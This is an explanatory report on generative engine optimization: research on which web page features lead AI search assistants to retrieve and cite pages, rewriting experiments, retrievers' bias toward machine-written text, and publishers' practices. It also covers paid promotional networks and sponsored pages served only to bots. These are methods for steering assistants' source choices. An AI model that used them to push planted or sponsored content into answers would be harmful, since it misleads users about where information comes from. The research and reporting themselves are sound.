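### Fifteen features of a page

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) examined retrieval and citation separately in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They used ChatGPT because they could see in its logs which pages it had retrieved but not cited. Their 282 questions came from BrowseComp, a set of deliberately obscure questions, each with a list of useful pages. Answering one of them requires finding a football match with a Brazilian referee, a certain number of yellow cards and an early injury.

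The researchers had ChatGPT label each page for 15 features, after checking that its labels were reliable. They then compared 894 useful pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 that it had not, and 229 cited pages with 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited. They used a regression to estimate how each feature was related to retrieval or citation when the other 14 stayed the same. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2.26, for example, would raise a 10% chance of retrieval to about 20%, and a ratio below 1 means a lower chance. A dash means the data showed no clear relationship.

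| Feature | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Sources cited in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | – |
| Summary at the top | – | 1.32 |
| Clear author, date or organization | 0.88 | – |
| Expert quotation | 0.87 | – |
| Authoritative tone | – | 0.75 |
| Explanations in plain language | – | 0.53 |
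| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Requests for passwords or other secrets | 0.43 | – |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | – |

The other three features (promotional wording without facts, unverified downloads and unsupported claims to be the only official source) had no clear relationship with either outcome.

Pages with a summary at the top were retrieved about as often as other pages but cited more often. Guerra and colleagues speculate that the model may read only the beginning of each page it retrieves. The results for fluent prose and plain language are stranger, and may be due to the questions asked. For a question about yellow cards in a match from the early 1990s, a bare match report is more useful than a polished article. Plain language might be more useful to someone travelling with a dog.

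Some of the weaker results may also be due to chance. With 15 features and two outcomes, one or two results would probably pass the usual test of significance even if none of the features mattered. The results for technical terms and fluent prose are far too strong to be explained this way, but the result for keyword stuffing only just passed.

### Good pages on popular websites

Even a strong correlation between a page feature and citations doesn't show that the feature caused them. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025), a study of pages about business software, concludes that metadata and structured data (labels that tell software what a page contains) are crucial for being found by AI search. Chen and Koudas found similar correlations when they compared pages across different websites. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had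 18% more citations, pages with a summary box 21% more, and pages with structured data 7.5% more.

Among pages on the same website, these advantages shrank or disappeared. Pages with question blocks had 3% fewer citations than pages without them, pages with summary boxes had 7% more, and pages with structured data had 5% fewer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The original advantages probably arose because popular websites use these features more. Question blocks appeared on 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites, but on only 23% of pages on the least-cited quarter.

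Relevance did predict citations. Among pages on the same site, each standard deviation of closer match between a page's title or best paragraph and users' questions was associated with about 15% more citations. Still, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a site, while how often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%.

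Comparing pages within one website can also mislead, since a company may assign its best writer to its most important page. To show that a feature causes citations, someone has to change only that feature.

### Text written by language models

In several experiments, AI systems favoured text that other AI systems had written. If assistants do this in practice, the Heron's owner could gain citations by having a chatbot reword her page, without adding any facts.

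Some of the evidence concerns dense retrievers, which represent questions and passages as lists of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with versions that the model Llama 2 had reworded without changing the meaning. A retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant machine-written passage first for 24.7% of 300 scientific claims and a relevant human-written one first for 15.3%. The two other retrievers they retested from earlier research showed the same bias.

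However, all three had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries with relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested a version of one of them, Contriever, from before that training. It favoured human-written passages, ranking them first in 27.7% of cases and machine-written ones first in 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers without this training favoured machine-written text in one collection and human-written text in another. So the bias comes from a very common way of training this kind of search and isn't inherent in it.

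Researchers disagree about why retrievers prefer text generated by language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to the text's low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations, it matched relevance hardly better than chance. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), superficial traits happen to correlate with relevance in the training data, and retrievers learn to use them as shortcuts for judging relevance.

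The bias also appears when language models do the choosing. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites earlier findings that rankers built on language models favour machine-written documents. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar preference among models that judge summaries. The largest differences come from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, reanalysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). Five models each chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

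The evidence is less clear on whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. Żatuchin put the extra preference at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. But in Nachimovsky and colleagues' simulations, a model that rewrote documents to raise their rank was more successful when the ranker used the same model. If all models have the same preferences, publishers can use one machine-polished page for every assistant; otherwise, they might want a different version for each.

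These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared texts that differed in little except wording. A real assistant can also use search rankings and familiar brand names. OpenAI and Google disclose too little about their retrievers for outsiders to know how strong the bias is in their products.

### The same question twice

Random variation makes all these preferences harder to measure. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions about consumer topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. From one day to the next, the cited sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. At a similarity of 0.35, two lists of ten share about five sources. When the researchers repeated a question within 24 hours, the similarity was about the same, at 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the day-to-day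 variation came from randomness in the systems rather than changes on the web.

The differences between systems are still real. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two lists had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Similarity between different systems was much lower, at 0.11 to 0.18. Because even one system's lists vary this much, a preference that is clear across thousands of answers may not show up in the four that the Heron's owner has seen.

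Small changes in a question's wording can also change which sources AI Overviews use. When Grossman and colleagues made edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the similarity of the sources fell from 0.69 for identical questions to 0.49, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The answer can change too. When Kirsten and colleagues asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the AI Overview's answer was no, but five minutes later it was yes.

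The products also change over longer periods, often without notice. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the similarity between the old and new sources was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.45 for ordinary results. The average number of links in an AI Overview had fallen from 8.4 to 7.2. People outside Google cannot tell how much of these changes came from a new model, a new retrieval system or new web pages.

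### Where the preferences come from

Access is the clearest known reason AI assistants cite some sources and not others. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, and that all 21 block Google-Extended, which site owners can do to keep their content out of Gemini's training and citations. The block would keep these publishers out of Gemini's citations even if Google never chose to exclude them.

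AI Overviews also cited sites with this block less often than ordinary search did. This is harder to explain, because Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews. These sites may share another trait, such as paywalls, that the comparison did not account for.

What a model learned in training also affects which sources it cites. Among pages at the same rank, ChatGPT had 1.6 times the odds of citing one from a website it would have recommended without searching. That could be because the model learned which websites are good, but Chen and Koudas also ran an experiment in which the brand name alone made a difference. They attached different names to the same product descriptions and told the model that the names were random. The same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

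How much business interests affect which sources AI assistants cite is mostly guesswork. Google may have designed AI Overviews to favour YouTube, or videos may simply answer many questions well. OpenAI's agreements with publishers could lead it to cite its partners more often, but neither Grossman and colleagues nor Kirsten and colleagues tested for this. A study could check whether citations rise more for publishers after they sign an agreement than they do over the same period for similar publishers that don't sign one.

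The companies' instructions to their models are just as hard to assess. A developer could tell an assistant to rely on official sources for medical questions, and users would see only the citations. Chen and Koudas sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces without any such instructions, and Grossman and colleagues did the same with Gemini. If the instructions in the consumer apps favour certain sources, these tests would have missed that preference.

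## Does rewriting a page for an AI assistant get it cited?

The most direct way to test a rewrite is to change one page, leave its competitors alone, and ask the assistant the same question again. Aggarwal and colleagues did this in the 2023 paper that named generative engine optimization (GEO), and reported large gains. Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce them.

### Nine ways to rewrite a page

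Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries, including real searches, Oxford essay questions and questions written by GPT-4, and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. GPT-3.5 answered a query using the five pages and cited them. The researchers then picked one page at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again. Their main results come from 1,000 queries set aside for testing.

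Three of the nine rewriting methods added quotations, statistics or references to sources. Five others made the prose more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, or added technical terms or unusual words. The last was keyword stuffing, an old technique that adds words from the query to the page.

The paper's main measure of visibility is the version of its word count that favours sentences near the top:

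visibility = (sum of w × e^(−k/n) over the sentences that cite the page) / (words in the whole answer)

Here w is the number of words in a sentence, k is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two pages, each is credited with half of its words.

Suppose an answer has three sentences, of 20, 10 and 10 words. The first cites the Anchor's page, the second cites the Heron's, and the third cites both. The weights are e^(−1/3), e^(−2/3) and e^(−1), or about 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368. The Anchor scores (20 × 0.717 + 5 × 0.368)/40, or about 0.40, and the Heron scores (10 × 0.513 + 5 × 0.368)/40, or about 0.17. Rescaling the scores in each answer to add up to 100%, as the researchers did, gives the Anchor 70% and the Heron 30%.

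With five pages sharing each answer, an unmodified page had an average score of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. In a second set of runs, keyword stuffing made no difference (19.8% with and without it), while quotations still raised the score to 27.1%.

The researchers also tried 200 queries on Perplexity. They could not tell Perplexity which web pages to read, so they uploaded the texts as files. Adding quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. This tested how Perplexity uses documents it is given, without involving its search. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) complains that people often treat the researchers' figure of "up to 40%" as a general promise of ranking highly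 in ChatGPT.

Some of the added facts also had no source. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The 70% figure is substantial new information, although the paper presents such edits as adding none. If the figure is false, the rewrite is deceptive, not just cosmetic.

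Newer models may invent facts less often, but the 2023 paper gives no rate for comparison. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, a Claude model checked 3,472 rewrites that a GPT model had produced and flagged 3.4% for unsupported facts. If a shop rewrites a page ten times and each rewrite carries the same independent 3.4% risk, the page has about a 29% chance of picking up at least one invented fact.

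### A second test finds almost nothing

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested eight of the nine methods, leaving out keyword stuffing, and added two new ones. One combined several kinds of rewriting. The other, "LLM guidance", put a short structured summary at the top of the page for the model to read. The benchmark has more than 1,900 queries in six domains. For retail products, video games and books, the model had to recommend five items from a list of up to ten. For web questions, news and debates, it had to write an answer with citations.

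They measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. If an answer cited the Heron fourth before the rewrite and second afterwards, the gain was two.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three of the 60 combinations of method and domain in the main table showed a statistically significant gain (the figure in the paper's text is 54 combinations). LLM guidance moved pages up by 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and the combined rewrite moved them up by 0.18 in retail. No method helped significantly for news, debates or web questions, and adding statistics moved pages in debates down by 0.80 places on average. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain in any domain.

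Results varied from page to page, which the averages don't show. LLM guidance left 61.0% of retail pages in the same position, moved 26.2% up and moved 12.8% down. A publisher who tried it once and rose two places could easily conclude, wrongly, that it works every time.

Putting a page first in the text that the model reads had a much larger effect. In retail it moved the page up by 2.77 places, almost eight times as much as the best rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. But they compare rewriting a page, which the Heron's owner can do this afternoon, with coming first in the search results, which her SEO may not achieve. She would gain the full 2.77 places only if it did.

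### Why do the two studies disagree?

Puerto and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the two studies to the metrics. They argue that a page can account for more words in an answer without the model preferring it, and that the 2023 paper's position-adjusted scores show "a general decrease".

The 2023 results don't support this. Eight of the nine methods beat the unmodified page on the position-adjusted measure, and the 41% gain from quotations is on that measure. The adjusted scores are slightly lower than the plain word counts (27.2 against 27.8 for quotations), which may be the decrease that Puerto and colleagues meant. But the unmodified page also scores lower (19.3 against 19.5), so the difference between the two measures doesn't show whether rewriting helped.

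Their broader point has some merit, because one measure can rise while the other stays the same. In the example above, if the sentence about the Heron grows from 10 words to 20, the Heron's unscaled visibility rises from 0.17 to 0.24. The answer still cites the Anchor first, so *C-SEO Bench* would record no gain.

But the choice of measure is probably not the main explanation. *Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) tested the nine original methods on the 2023 benchmark with three newer models and a similar word-and-position measure. All nine did worse than leaving the page alone. With GPT-4o-mini, visibility fell from 13.3% to between 10.9% and 12.2%, depending on the method. It fell from 8.9% to between 4.6% and 5.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.2% to between 2.8% and 3.7% with Qwen-plus.

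The most likely reason is that the answering models have changed, and that GPT-3.5 responded unusually strongly to quotations and figures. But Liu and Xu also changed the pages. They added an advertiser's page written by GPT-4o-mini to Google's five results, rather than editing one of the five. Rewriting may do little for text that a language model has already written. Liu and Xu were also comparing the nine methods with their own new system, so they had little incentive to make those methods perform as well as possible. A cleaner test would repeat the 2023 experiment and change only the answering model.

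### When everyone rewrites

Both studies also looked at what happens when competing pages use the same method. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to sources to all five pages at once, pages that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while those ranked first lost 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics produced similar shifts. The researchers saw this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large companies.

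The percentages make the shift look more lopsided than it is, partly because the fifth page had so little visibility to begin with. If the first page started with 30% of the visibility and the fifth with 8%, a 30% loss for the first and a 115% gain for the fifth would each come to about nine percentage points.

Puerto and colleagues raised the share of competing pages using a method from one in ten to all ten. They tested their two best methods in retail and video games, where these had produced gains. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily towards zero as more pages used the method.

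This is partly arithmetic, because a list has only one first place and ten pages cannot all move up. The curve also shows only averages, so it could hide the kind of transfer from first to fifth that the 2023 paper reports. In both experiments, when some pages gain, others lose. Puerto and colleagues cite, for contrast, earlier research on covert attacks that found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each publisher has a reason to attack but all do worse when everyone does.

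### Getting past the search step

In all these experiments, the model had the page in front of it from the start. A real page has to be found first. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(the assistant searches) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if retrieved)

Suppose these chances are 80%, 10% and 15% for the Heron's page, which gives 1.2% overall. A rewrite that raises the last chance to 20% makes the page a third more likely to be cited once found. But if it also lowers the middle chance to 7%, the overall chance falls to 1.12%, leaving the owner slightly worse off.

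In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system to test for this, with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries from nine domains. A retriever fetches passages that share words with the query, a second model reorders them by relevance, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. The researchers chose a page that had reached the top ten, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back into the collection and ran the search again.

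On average, rewriting the main text hurt the page at every step. The share of pages in the retriever's top 20 fell from 58% to 53%. After reordering, only 84% were still in the top ten, where all of them had started. The share cited in the answer fell from 50% to 47%. The rules learned by Wu and colleagues' AutoGEO did worst, reducing citations by 22%, because they tended to produce long pages that strayed from the words people search for. Other rewrites replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence".

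The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The first column shows the relative change in visibility in the 2023 paper, the middle two show the places gained in *C-SEO Bench*, and the last shows the relative change in the citation rate in *SAGEO Arena* when only the main text changed.

| Rewrite | GPT-3.5, five fixed pages | GPT-4o-mini, retail | GPT-4o-mini, web questions | GPT-5-mini, with search |
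|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | +0.06 | 0.00 | −7% |
| Statistics | +31% | −0.07 | −0.53 | −4% |
| More fluent prose | +28% | +0.06 | +0.03 | −1% |
| References to sources | +27% | −0.01 | +0.03 | −4% |
| Technical terms | +18% | +0.05 | +0.01 | −6% |
| Simpler language | +14% | +0.03 | +0.02 | −4% |
| Authoritative tone | +10% | +0.11 | −0.04 | −3% |
| Unusual words | +6% | +0.09 | −0.07 | −8% |

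The last column probably makes rewriting look worse than it is. Every page began in the top ten, so at the reordering step it could only stay there or drop out. Almost any edit, even a harmless one, would push a few pages from tenth place to eleventh, and the experiment could not record successes such as a rewrite that lifted a page from fifteenth place to eighth.

The retriever also penalizes synonyms more than ChatGPT's search seems to. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking tracks similarity in meaning more closely than shared words. When Kim and colleagues switched to a retriever that compares meanings, the average loss at the retrieval step shrank from 9% to 2%. Rewriting still lowered the citation rate, from 77% to 68%, when a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the answers.

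Rewriting only the title, short description, headings and structured data, which describe the page to search engines, worked better. The share of pages in the top 20 rose from 58% to 71%, but the citation rate rose only from 50% to 52%. Kim and colleagues then designed a method that puts key names and numbers into these fields and moves the main claim to the start of the text. It raised the citation rate to 58%, the best result in the study.

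They designed that method after seeing what had failed in the same collection, so it still needs to be tested on another one. Their search system also gave each of these fields as much weight as the main text, which may overstate the fields' importance. The evidence from real assistants is mixed. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, those whose titles matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely got 16.8% more citations from Gemini. They found no difference for ChatGPT, which rewrites the questions before searching.

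### Formatting, position and relevance

Headings and lists are among the easiest changes a publisher can make. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested them on a recent model, GPT-5.4, in *CITECHOICE*. They had an agent running on the model search the web for everyday questions, and kept a fixed record of each search. They then picked 113 pairs of pages where both pages in each pair supported the same fact. For one page in each pair, they made two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings, lists or tables, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

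The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average. The share of answers that cited the page at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so that effect may be zero. Formatting seems mainly to add citations to pages the model would have cited anyway. The answers in this test had a median of 29 citation markers, and an assistant that cites three pages once each has much less room for extra citations.

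The researchers also found no simple way to get a page cited. Putting each sentence of the prose version on its own line in a list, without changing any words, raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points across all the pairs, but lowered it by 5 points in a subset that they ran twice. Chance also plays a large part. When they regenerated an answer from identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

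The experiment also casts doubt on how much position matters. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw at the top of a list and 42.8% of those in fifth place. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two comparable pages, the higher place raised the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it made no difference. Top-ranked pages probably get most of their advantage from being more relevant. Chen and Koudas's reordering test found an effect for ChatGPT's model and none for Gemini's, which also suggests that the large effect in *C-SEO Bench* depends on the model and the task.

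The evidence is strongest for relevance. *What Gets Cited* (2026) compared pairs of product reviews that differed in only one of 18 factors, using invented brand names so that familiarity with real ones could not affect the results. According to Martinez, relevance and position mattered most for which page an answer cited first, across 252,000 trials on six models. Stating a price or a recent date also helped, while formatting alone did little.

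Chen and Koudas found the same pattern on the live web. They compared 4,513 pages that assistants had cited from internet providers' websites with 5,262 pages from the same sites that assistants had never cited. A page's odds of being cited were 11.9 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how closely its best paragraph matched users' questions. This is a correlation, and some of the uncited pages were presumably never meant to answer such questions. A closer match can be an honest improvement or a cosmetic one, and none of these experiments was designed to tell the two apart.

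### Rewriting by trial and error

Newer systems try many versions of a page and keep what works, rather than relying on a fixed list of tricks. Liu and Xu's FeatGEO describes a page by 13 settings, such as its length and how many statistics it contains, and has a language model write a page to match. It tests each version beside competing pages, scores it for visibility and quality, and varies the most successful settings. By default it tries eight versions in each of eight rounds and evaluates each version five times. Liu and Xu report that it increased visibility with all three models on which the nine older methods had failed.

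*AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a growing collection of rewriting strategies. A second model, the critic, learns to predict which strategies will suit a given page, so the system can learn from fewer real answers. Yuan and colleagues report average gains of 46.4%. They also found that in nearly half of their test cases, none of the nine strategies they started with improved visibility, which helps explain why a method can work well in one example but have no effect on average.

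These results suggest that rewriting can work. Martinez describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of online shopping, where ten of fifteen handwritten rewriting instructions were useless or harmful, but instructions refined through repeated testing did better. Trial and error may work better than general advice because it adapts to a particular topic and model.

However, both systems were tested on pages the model had already received, so they could fail at the search step, as AutoGEO did. AgenticGEO's rewriting model is also given the query, which a publisher seldom knows exactly. Generating hundreds of trial answers is also easier for an agency with software than for a hotel owner with four evenings.

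A small model may soon make it cheaper to test whether rewriting a page gets it cited. Bajemon and Rochet (2026) released the model in *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, and it ranks pages by their likely share of citations. Its rankings correlated at about 0.55 with those of ten AI systems given the same pages. Agreement among the ten systems was 0.70, so a version of a page that does well with one has a fair chance of doing well with others, provided they find it.

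### Visits to a real website

Publishers usually want visitors or customers, and the evidence is thinnest on whether rewriting a page brings them. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that had a stable effect on whether assistants find a page or on what users do afterwards, both over time and across assistants.

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) is one of the few attempts to measure visits. It tracked the traffic that ChatGPT sent to a single website. From January 2026, the site's operators gave one section question-style titles and short summaries that could stand alone as answers. They also merged duplicate addresses and created pages at nonexistent addresses that AI crawlers had requested.

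Visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold across the whole site, but they also grew 3.5-fold on pages outside the changed section, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth, the estimated effect of the changes was to multiply visits by 1.82 (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54). A more cautious check, which looked for similar jumps at other times, gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance remains a possible explanation. The site also gained new pages, so nobody can tell how many of the extra visits came from rewriting the old ones.

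## What are people now publishing for AI assistants to find?

Most rewrites did little in the experiments, but companies are publishing for AI assistants anyway. The evidence about what they publish is uneven. Executives are good sources on their own companies' websites, but not on other companies'. Researchers who count pages can show how common a practice is but usually have to guess why people adopted it. Many of the most quoted numbers come from businesses that sell GEO tools or advice. These businesses have a lot of data, but they also profit when GEO looks widespread.

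### Lists that put their publisher first

A company that sells project management software publishes "The 10 best project management tools" on its blog and ranks its own product first. Marketers call this a self-promotional listicle. They used such lists to climb Google's rankings for years before assistants could search the web, so a company that publishes one isn't necessarily writing for assistants.

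Software companies commonly publish lists of the best products in their category and rank their own first. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, checked 250 Google searches for the best software of various kinds. In 169 of them (67.6%), the results included a list whose publisher had ranked itself first. DoorLoop ranked itself seventh on its own list of rental management software, but this was unusual. Makers of physical products rarely publish such lists because they don't want to recommend competitors, even in lower positions.

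Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, but anyone can repeat a count of Google results. It is harder to tell how much assistants rely on these lists. When Allsopp asked ChatGPT for 750 recommendations of software, products and agencies, 43.8% of the source pages were "best" lists on blogs, many of them by third parties. Requests for recommendations naturally favor such lists. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* looked at a wider set of brand questions and found that ranked lists made up 35.7% of the cited articles, guides and other informative pages, and about 21% of all citations.

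Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, examined 232,000 citations of lists in AI answers about software between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% went to lists that recommended their publisher's own product. For ChatGPT, the figure was 3.6%. Wells works for Peec AI, which sells software for tracking AI answers. The company's short version of the study, *Self-promotional listicles still get cited*, presents the result as 11% of AI search citations, but the sample contained only lists, so the share of all citations must be lower.

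People who sell advice disagree about whether companies should publish such lists. Allsopp concluded that software companies and agencies should. Wells recommended against it because customers or search engines might punish companies that do. *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reported that citations had fallen by 30% in a month, but Wells saw no lasting decline over twelve weeks. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, by the SEO consultant Lily Ray, warns that Google may cite a company's list and then recommend the rivals on it.

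### Answers at the top and copies for machines

Another common piece of advice is to begin a page with the answer, or to add a summary or a list of questions. Axios, an American news company, is the best-known advocate. In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, its chief executive, VandeHei (2026), wrote that its house format "works wonders with AI". The format puts the most important point first and the context second, often in bullet points. Axios was writing this way years before ChatGPT existed, so it did not adopt the format for AI assistants. But the companies it now advises may be changing how they write for that reason. VandeHei wrote that Axios was working with some of them to see whether they could get similar results.

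Some publishers also make a separate version of their site for machines. In 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a file that lists a website's most useful pages with a short note on each. It is written in Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings and links with punctuation. Google tells site owners they don't need such a file. Other publishers go further and make a Markdown copy of every page, without the design and images. Time magazine began doing this in 2026. In Digiday's article *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the chief executive of Mobian, the advertising technology company that makes Time's copies, said about 15% of brands had Markdown pages. Mobian sells this service, and it is unclear which brands the figure covers.

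A copy made for AI assistants with the same words as the original differs only in format. It becomes a different publication once it contains something the human version lacks.

Amazon launched Rufus, a shopping assistant for its own store, in 2024, and said it drew on product listings, customer reviews, shoppers' questions and the wider web. Amazon had long told sellers to write clear titles and fill in every product detail, and Rufus gave them another reason to do so. Amazon's statements and advice are good evidence of what it wants from sellers, but they don't show how many have rewritten their listings.

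### Nine followers

A company can also pay for a mention on somebody else's site. In one of Chen and Koudas's datasets, a client's own website received 2.6% of the citations, competitors' sites 46.7%, and third-party sites 50.8%. A marketing manager who sees numbers like these will probably spend part of the budget on other sites.

The best count of such paid mentions comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, researchers invented a company, paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting it and noted which accounts published them. They searched for the other brands these accounts promoted, which led them to more accounts and brands. They counted an account as part of the network if it was recently active and showed signs of coordination, such as using the same titles as another account or repeatedly posting about a brand within a day of several other accounts.

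The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid promotion. The only articles they know were paid for are the two they ordered. They inferred the rest, mostly from the titles. A person who checked 153 articles from one platform agreed with 89% of the labels, so the total is approximate.

Nearly all the promotion for lesser-known brands was for ordinary things such as skincare, liver tablets and courses. On the main accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, ranked lists grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while press releases declined. Chinese assistants were adding web search at the time, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Most of the growth in lists came from new accounts. Among accounts that were busy in both years, the median share of lists rose only from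 7% to 10%.

The median Bilibili account had nine followers, so the articles were not meant for the accounts' fans. But ordinary search engines, as well as AI assistants, could have found them.

One bicycle brand appeared in 1,185 articles by 188 accounts, many of which ranked it as the "king" of road bikes above four "queens". In March 2026 a national television programme exposed the trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO), using ranked lists as its example. Such lists fell from 50% of the network's main Bilibili promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until that September, when it switched to articles that warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" standing.

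Agencies also sell Reddit posts and comments as a way to appear in AI answers, but the evidence for this is mostly their own marketing. VandeHei complains that Reddit and LinkedIn are filling up with AI-written content. Some of it may be meant for assistants to find, but a planted hotel recommendation looks much like one from a grateful guest. The count in *GEOHunter* covers only Chinese platforms, where the researchers could start from the vendor's own articles.

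### News publishers and the missing visitors

News publishers have a stronger motive than most to rethink what they publish. Google Search sent 40% fewer visitors to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic. The decline was twice as steep as the year before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Visits from Google's Discover feed also fell faster, while direct visits grew (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). Ziff Davis, a large company, said its unpaid Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

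VandeHei cites Chartbeat figures showing that small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, compared with 22% for large publishers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that ChatGPT more than tripled the page views it sent to publishers in 2025, but chatbots still accounted for under 1% of publishers' page views.

Some comparisons exaggerate the decline. In *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) show that US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but the first of those months included a presidential election. Chartbeat's figures also cannot separate the effect of AI summaries from that of Google's other changes. Still, the summaries give readers little reason to leave Google. In a Pew study that Abu-Fadel describes, people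 clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview only 1% of the time.

Editors say they have changed what they measure and their job titles more than how they write. Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI system drafted before human editing, summarizes interviews from the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*. Axios tests questions people are likely to ask and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Jessie Willms of the Guardian wouldn't necessarily make GEO a priority until a newsroom has done the basics of SEO. Digiday reported that the New York Times now has its former technical SEO lead in charge of AI and "off-platform discovery". Executives at Axios, Forbes, Consumer Reports and Hearst told Patterson (2026) that they were adding structured content and original reporting to what they already did for search.

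Publishers also say they want to do more original reporting. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who planned to focus on it and on video. This is partly a move away from articles that an assistant can easily replace. If they follow through, AI assistants will have changed journalism even though journalists aren't writing for them.

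It is easier to check what newspapers did in the years before Google introduced AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found no sign that large news publishers responded to ChatGPT by producing more text. But interactive elements on their pages grew by 68.1% relative to retail websites, which Zhao and Berman interpret as a move towards content that language models can't easily copy. Advertising and targeting technology, which doesn't make articles harder to copy, grew by 50.1% relative to the same websites. Some publishers may simply have been trying to earn more from each remaining visitor.

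### Time and Axios sell their place in the answers

A publisher that assistants cite often can sell that prominence to advertisers. In June 2026, at a Press Gazette event during the Cannes advertising festival, Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said that people who visit time.com see the normal website, while bots go to the Markdown pages. Ponsford reported in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (2026) that Time was producing sponsored content for brands and sending it to those pages. Howard also described a planned product that Time would never publish on the web, which he called "just marketing to the bots".

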